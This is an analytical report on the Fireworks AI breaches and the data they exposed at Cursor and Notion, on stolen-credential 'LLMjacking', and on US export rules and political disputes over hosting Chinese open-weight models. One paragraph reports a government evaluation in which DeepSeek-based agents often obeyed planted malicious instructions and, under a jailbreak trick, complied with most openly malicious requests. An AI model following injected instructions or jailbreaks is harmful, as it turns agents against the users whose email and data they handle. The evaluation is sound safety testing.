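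Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agent's work, mostly from 2025. Some of those records still contained API credentials. Intruders used these credentials to get into more of Cursor's systems, according to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026). On 29 October they replaced Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace with a malicious copy that tried to install a back door on developers' machines. The copy stayed up for about 11 hours, based on the times in Rojas's *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (2026). Cursor's *Security notice*, published that day, put the number of affected users at 5,000 or fewer. Cursor did not link the attack to the Fireworks key until a report of 13 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé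 volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026). Cursor estimated that the intruders had exposed the agent records of fewer than 0.05% of its users.

Notion makes workplace software with a built-in AI assistant. Fireworks told it on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted all its data there on 4 November. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached customer data too, and on 8 November it confirmed the final set of affected data. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected. The data included transcripts of chats with Notion's assistant. Most had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from, but people paste passwords and clients' names into chats. Notion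 advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had shared.

Zero data retention could not have protected Uber or Cursor, because the intruders had keys to the customers' own storage and did not need stored prompts.

### How Notion's chats leaked

In the Notion case, Fireworks reported no evidence that prompts, outputs or inference traffic had leaked, yet the intruders obtained chats between Notion's users and its AI.

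Notion used Fireworks to serve open-weight models inside its product and for Insights, a feature that shows a company's administrators how their staff use AI. For Insights, Notion saved chat transcripts and sent them to Fireworks for a model to classify. Fireworks therefore received the transcripts as material to analyse, separately from the original conversations.

The most likely explanation is that Fireworks counts these transcripts as stored datasets, not inference traffic. Companies with a lot of text to classify often use a batch service, and Fireworks exempts its Batch API from zero retention. DoNews reports that after the breaches, Fireworks also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for batch inference, which is consistent with this explanation. But Notion's notice doesn't mention the Batch API, so this is a guess.

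*Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Fireworks had promised Notion by contract to keep no data. According to Notion's help page, the company's investigation then found that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Either Fireworks broke its promise, or the two companies disagreed about which services it covered. Cornelißen sensibly concludes that zero retention is a contractual promise, not a technical barrier. Neither customers nor regulators can easily check from outside whether a provider is keeping that promise.

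### Stolen access

Fireworks blamed a trade that security researchers call LLMjacking. Thieves steal credentials for AI services, use the access or resell it, and leave the victim with the bill. Greig reports that Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant described cases in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and said that some organizations' bills reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Some groups only break in and leave the resale to others. The security training organization SANS reports that in March 2026 an attacker used up $600,000 of API credits belonging to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

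Fireworks should be able to detect theft on this scale without reading any prompts. At its prices for Kimi K3, $100,000 buys about 24 billion tokens, assuming ten tokens of fresh input for each token of output. That is six times the average customer's daily use. A spending cap or an alarm on sudden growth in usage would catch many such cases within hours. Neither would catch someone who bought a little stolen access and spent $46 of it on an attack, because that usage would be too small to stand out from the account owner's normal traffic.

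Stolen access also gets round identity checks, and the person using it may have bought it from a criminal reseller. If Fireworks suspends the account, the victim loses access too. Fireworks can instead cancel the stolen key, which works quickly once somebody notices the theft, but the buyer may already have another. Account controls are still useful because stealing or buying a key takes more effort than signing up. Uber, Cursor and Notion did not report that intruders had used a Fireworks-hosted model to attack anyone.

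### The cost of keeping more

The obvious way to improve detection is to store prompts, as OpenAI does. If Fireworks kept everything for 30 days, at about 4 bytes per token, it would hold

40 trillion × 30 × 4 bytes = 4.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 4.8 petabytes.

Fireworks could afford the disks, but they would hold a month of source code, contracts and private conversations from thousands of companies. The October intruders got into both customer accounts and development machines. Uber, Cursor and Notion suffered because of keys and files that Fireworks held for ordinary business reasons. A monitoring archive would have given the intruders much more to look for.

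Fireworks has since replaced credentials, removed excess access rights, isolated affected systems and tightened its logging, according to DoNews. These changes should make any stored data safer, though outsiders cannot yet tell by how much.

A host could monitor misuse without keeping every prompt. It could run a filter on each prompt in memory and save only the score, so that a series of mildly suspicious requests from one account would add up. Stolen scores would reveal far less than stolen prompts. The host could save full prompts only after an account passed some threshold, or only for models with serious hacking ability, and keep them away from development machines. This would miss some attacks, and honest security testers would set off many of the alarms. Fireworks would also have to change the promise it makes to customers, some of whom chose it for that promise. A bank with a good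 reason to refuse could apply for an exemption, as OpenAI's customers already do.

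## Chinese models on American chips: export controls and proposed bans

Fireworks applies the same terms of service to Chinese and American models. By July 2026, according to Huxiu, American officials were discussing whether to ban Chinese models. Existing American export controls deal mainly with chips. They limit how much computing power a Chinese company can get, but they do not stop Fireworks from serving a Chinese model to Americans.

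### Four transactions

Shipping advanced AI chips to China requires a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. BIS used to refuse these licences as a matter of policy, but in January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for certain chips. Buyers must screen their own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). BIS (2026) also requires a licence for chips sent to Chinese companies' offices and subsidiaries in other countries.

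BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy NVIDIA's best chips could therefore rent them in a third country. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule against this. Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen trace the rule largely to a scandal over NVIDIA and a company called Megaspeed.

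The government also tried to control exports of model weights. In January 2025 BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created a control category for the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the category. The removal did not affect Kimi because the category covered only closed weights.

Export controls barely apply to serving weights published by a Chinese company, the transaction that matters most to Fireworks, because the weights come into the United States from China and no chips leave. A ban on serving them would need another legal basis, such as the Commerce Department's power over technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software.

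### The remote-access rule

The new BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "direct or indirect access" to a lot of computing power "to or for" certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. BIS will judge applications case by case.

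The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. If an overseas data centre later starts supplying a Chinese company with that much computing power, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

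BIS drew the line at 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each operation. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

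989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Newer chips have a higher total processing performance (TPP), so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold. At Fireworks' list price of $8.00 an hour, 760 H100s would cost about $53 million a year. That is around 5% of Fireworks' annualized revenue, so the company probably has few customers that large, of any nationality.

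The threshold restricts training more than inference. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training computation above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But the same chips have enough memory for about 40 copies of Kimi K3's weights. Because the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, a Chinese company might try to stay below it by renting chips at several unconnected sites. This would be very awkward for training, in which chips constantly exchange results, but much easier for inference, because each copy of a model can run independently.

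BIS is less clear about whether the rule covers data centres in the United States. It refers to data centres "wherever located" in one passage and to "overseas data centers" in others. The licence requirement depends on an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer, and in the regulations the last term refers to changes within a foreign country. The rule therefore probably does not apply to chips that a data centre in the United States buys and keeps there, whoever uses them. Fireworks charges extra to keep work in the United States, which suggests that some of its other work runs abroad.

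### What the rule means for Fireworks

The rule is weeks old, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Some of its effects on an inference host are still open to interpretation.

Fireworks almost certainly needs no licence to serve Kimi to an American bank, because the rule depends on who receives the computing power and the bank is not a Chinese company. The work could be considered partly "for" Moonshot because it makes Moonshot's model more popular, but that reading would cover nearly every use of a Chinese model. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round chip controls through data centres in third countries, which has little to do with an American bank.

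If the customer has its headquarters in China, Fireworks or its suppliers could need a licence. The rule covers indirect access, even though an API customer never controls a chip, and BIS mentions running advanced models as well as training them. The customer would have to use a great deal of computing power to reach the threshold, and its use is harder to measure on the shared service, where thousands of customers take turns on the same chips. It is also unclear whether several Chinese customers' use is added together, because BIS's introduction refers to computing for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies".

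BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. Because Fireworks rents its chips, a data centre's owner may have to ask who Fireworks' customers are. This may be the closest thing in current American law to an identity check on a host's customers. It would identify a Chinese parent company but not an American using a stolen payment card.

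BIS meant to control deals like renting chips to Moonshot. Such a rental would need a licence if it were above the threshold and the chips were at a foreign site. A smaller rental would fall outside this control, and a rental in the United States probably would too.

Paying Moonshot a licence fee or a share of revenue does not by itself give Moonshot any computing power, so the rule probably does not cover it. The words "to or for" are harder to apply if Moonshot signs up its own customers and pays Fireworks to answer their requests. Moonshot might never access the chips itself, but Fireworks would be running them on its behalf, and a regulator could reasonably call that computing "for" Moonshot. A contract that combined a revenue share with joint sales would be harder to classify, and Fireworks would be wise to ask BIS before signing one.

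### Whether hosting helps China

Bresnick and colleagues approve of the new rule but think it leaves a contradiction in American policy. The Trump administration wants the world to use American chips and American models, but as American chips spread, hosts are using them to serve Chinese models. Bresnick and colleagues name Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten as examples. They think hosting speeds up the adoption of Chinese models, which increases China's influence and brings its AI companies revenue.

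They make a good case that American infrastructure as a whole speeds the adoption of Chinese models. American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for foreign customers. If no data centre with American chips ran Chinese models, far fewer people outside China could use the large ones. The argument is much weaker for Fireworks alone, because its customers could move to other hosts.

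The effect on influence is harder to measure. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) argues that AI systems will affect how people understand the world, and that Chinese models could shift perceptions without repeating official propaganda. That is plausible for a chatbot that answers questions about history, but less so for a model that sorts invoices inside another company's product, whose users may not know the model is Chinese.

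Senator Tom Cotton made a related argument in a U.S. Senate letter to the Commerce Department, writing that a country whose models others build on can set standards and make those users dependent on it. He also cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. This appears to be Martin Casado's figure, which covers only start-ups that pitch open-source AI, so the share of all American start-ups is probably much smaller.

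The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. Replacing a model is much easier than replacing a mobile network, at least for a company that has not fine-tuned the model. Moonshot cannot switch off copies that others already hold, but it could stop publishing new models, which would leave companies that depend on Kimi with an ageing one.

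The revenue argument depends on the licence. The licences for DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 let hosts serve the models without paying. A developer earns money from other companies' hosting only if it writes a stricter licence or makes a separate deal. If Moonshot received a tenth of the price of the Kimi K3.1 Pro job that costs $3.09 through Microsoft, it would earn 31 cents, almost all of it profit. Moonshot would take in $3.00 if the customer bought from it directly, but it would have to pay for the chips.

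An American host could therefore reduce a Chinese developer's revenue by taking customers who would otherwise have bought from China. If the host shared its revenue with the developer, it would increase the developer's revenue from customers who would never have bought from China, such as a cautious bank. Bresnick and colleagues maintain that deployments bring Chinese developers direct revenue. The House committee also finds that China has begun to make money from its open-weight strategy, so future licences may be less generous.

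### The industry's answer

American technology companies defended open models in two letters in July 2026. The Little Tech Association, a new group representing start-ups, organized the first. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 companies signed it, including Y Combinator and Proton, and that they asked President Trump for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. Suhail Doshi, who founded the AI infrastructure company Particle, predicted that a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business at once. He reasoned that start-ups would have to switch to expensive closed models such as Anthropic's, according to 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026).

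That argument was stronger in July than it is now, because OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model, costs the same per token as Kimi K3.1 Pro. But competition from open models may be one reason for Sol's low price, and a start-up that switched to it could no longer run its model wherever it liked. Start-ups could also switch to American open models, but in early December the best of them was about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi. The House committee itself concludes that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete on price and performance.

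Fireworks signed the second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PYMNTS's *Microsoft and Nvidia Lead Push Against US Open-Source AI Restrictions* does not list it among the first signatories, but it is on the later list with Together AI and Baseten. More than 270 organizations eventually signed, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but Anthropic did not.

The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition between clouds and chip makers, and let organizations control their own data. They acknowledge that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. They oppose sweeping restrictions on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another model, but accept targeted action against unlawful copying. Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft Lead Call for Open-Weight AI Models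 After Kimi* that the letter does not mention China or Moonshot, and adds that wider use of open models could increase sales of NVIDIA's chips. Fireworks has an even more direct interest, since most of the models it featured in November were Chinese.

### Where the data goes and how the model behaves

Using a host outside China addresses one of the main objections to Chinese AI. When an American bank uses Kimi through Fireworks, its prompts go to machines that Fireworks controls, and Moonshot does not receive them. The weights cannot transmit data by themselves. The bank may still worry about theft, especially after the October breaches, but it would have the same worry if it used an American model on Fireworks.

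Hosting the model in America does not change how it behaves. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. Agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

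The differences are too large to ignore, even though the Commerce Department wants American models to win and developers have since replaced the models it tested. A company that lets an agent read its email should care a great deal about the first result, whichever country the server is in.

Hosts can reduce some of these problems with filters or further training, but they have to find the problems first. The House committee warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Microsoft's letter counters that outsiders can examine open models and find their weaknesses, as they can with open-source software. Huxiu objects that nobody can read billions of parameters the way a programmer reads code. Researchers can test open weights more freely than a closed API, but they may still miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

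### Accusations, listings and bans

The Kimi K3 dispute escalated on 22 July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models contained "watermarks" from American ones and threatened sanctions.

Some researchers doubted the accusation because Moonshot released K3 about two weeks after Anthropic restored public access to Fable on 1 July. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued that distillation alone could not produce such a model so quickly. The short gap is good evidence against the idea that Moonshot simply copied Fable in July, but it does not rule out a smaller role for distillation. People had also used Fable before access was restored, so any distillation could have begun earlier.

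In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. By mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. On 20 November the House committee still recommended that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction".

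No one may supply items covered by the export regulations to a foreign organization on the Entity List without a licence. BIS added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, citing its role in China's military modernization. In early November 2026, Fireworks still featured two versions of Zhipu's GLM 5.3. If BIS listed Moonshot, Fireworks could likewise still download and serve Kimi. The listing could stop Fireworks from sending Moonshot controlled hardware or unpublished technology, such as some of the custom software Fireworks writes to run models faster. Some hosts might also drop Kimi to avoid trouble.

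Treasury sanctions could go further by blocking Moonshot's property, which would bar Fireworks from paying it a licence fee or doing other business with it without permission. Fireworks might still be able to serve weights that Moonshot had already published, depending on the order and the licence, but a company that wanted certainty would probably stop.

Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Such bans protect official data from DeepSeek's app, but they may not cover a product that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server.

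Bessent has also suggested making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Huxiu. The House committee finds that much of this use is hard to track. Hosts could help because their records show which customers use Chinese models, though those records would miss companies that run the weights themselves. Disclosure would be far less burdensome than a ban and would let hospitals or power companies find out which models their suppliers use.

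### Closed models can disappear

The government can force a closed model off the market much more easily than an open-weight one. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. A single order was enough because Anthropic controlled access to them. The department let the models return on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in Lawfare, treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system.

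A similar order to Fireworks about Kimi K3 would remove the model only from Fireworks' service, since other hosts and anyone who had downloaded the weights could still run it.

In a 2026 letter, a group of U.S. senators told the administration that its unpredictable approach gives companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. A business that lost access to its best closed model for 19 days in June could reasonably decide to keep a copy of Kimi, one of those models.
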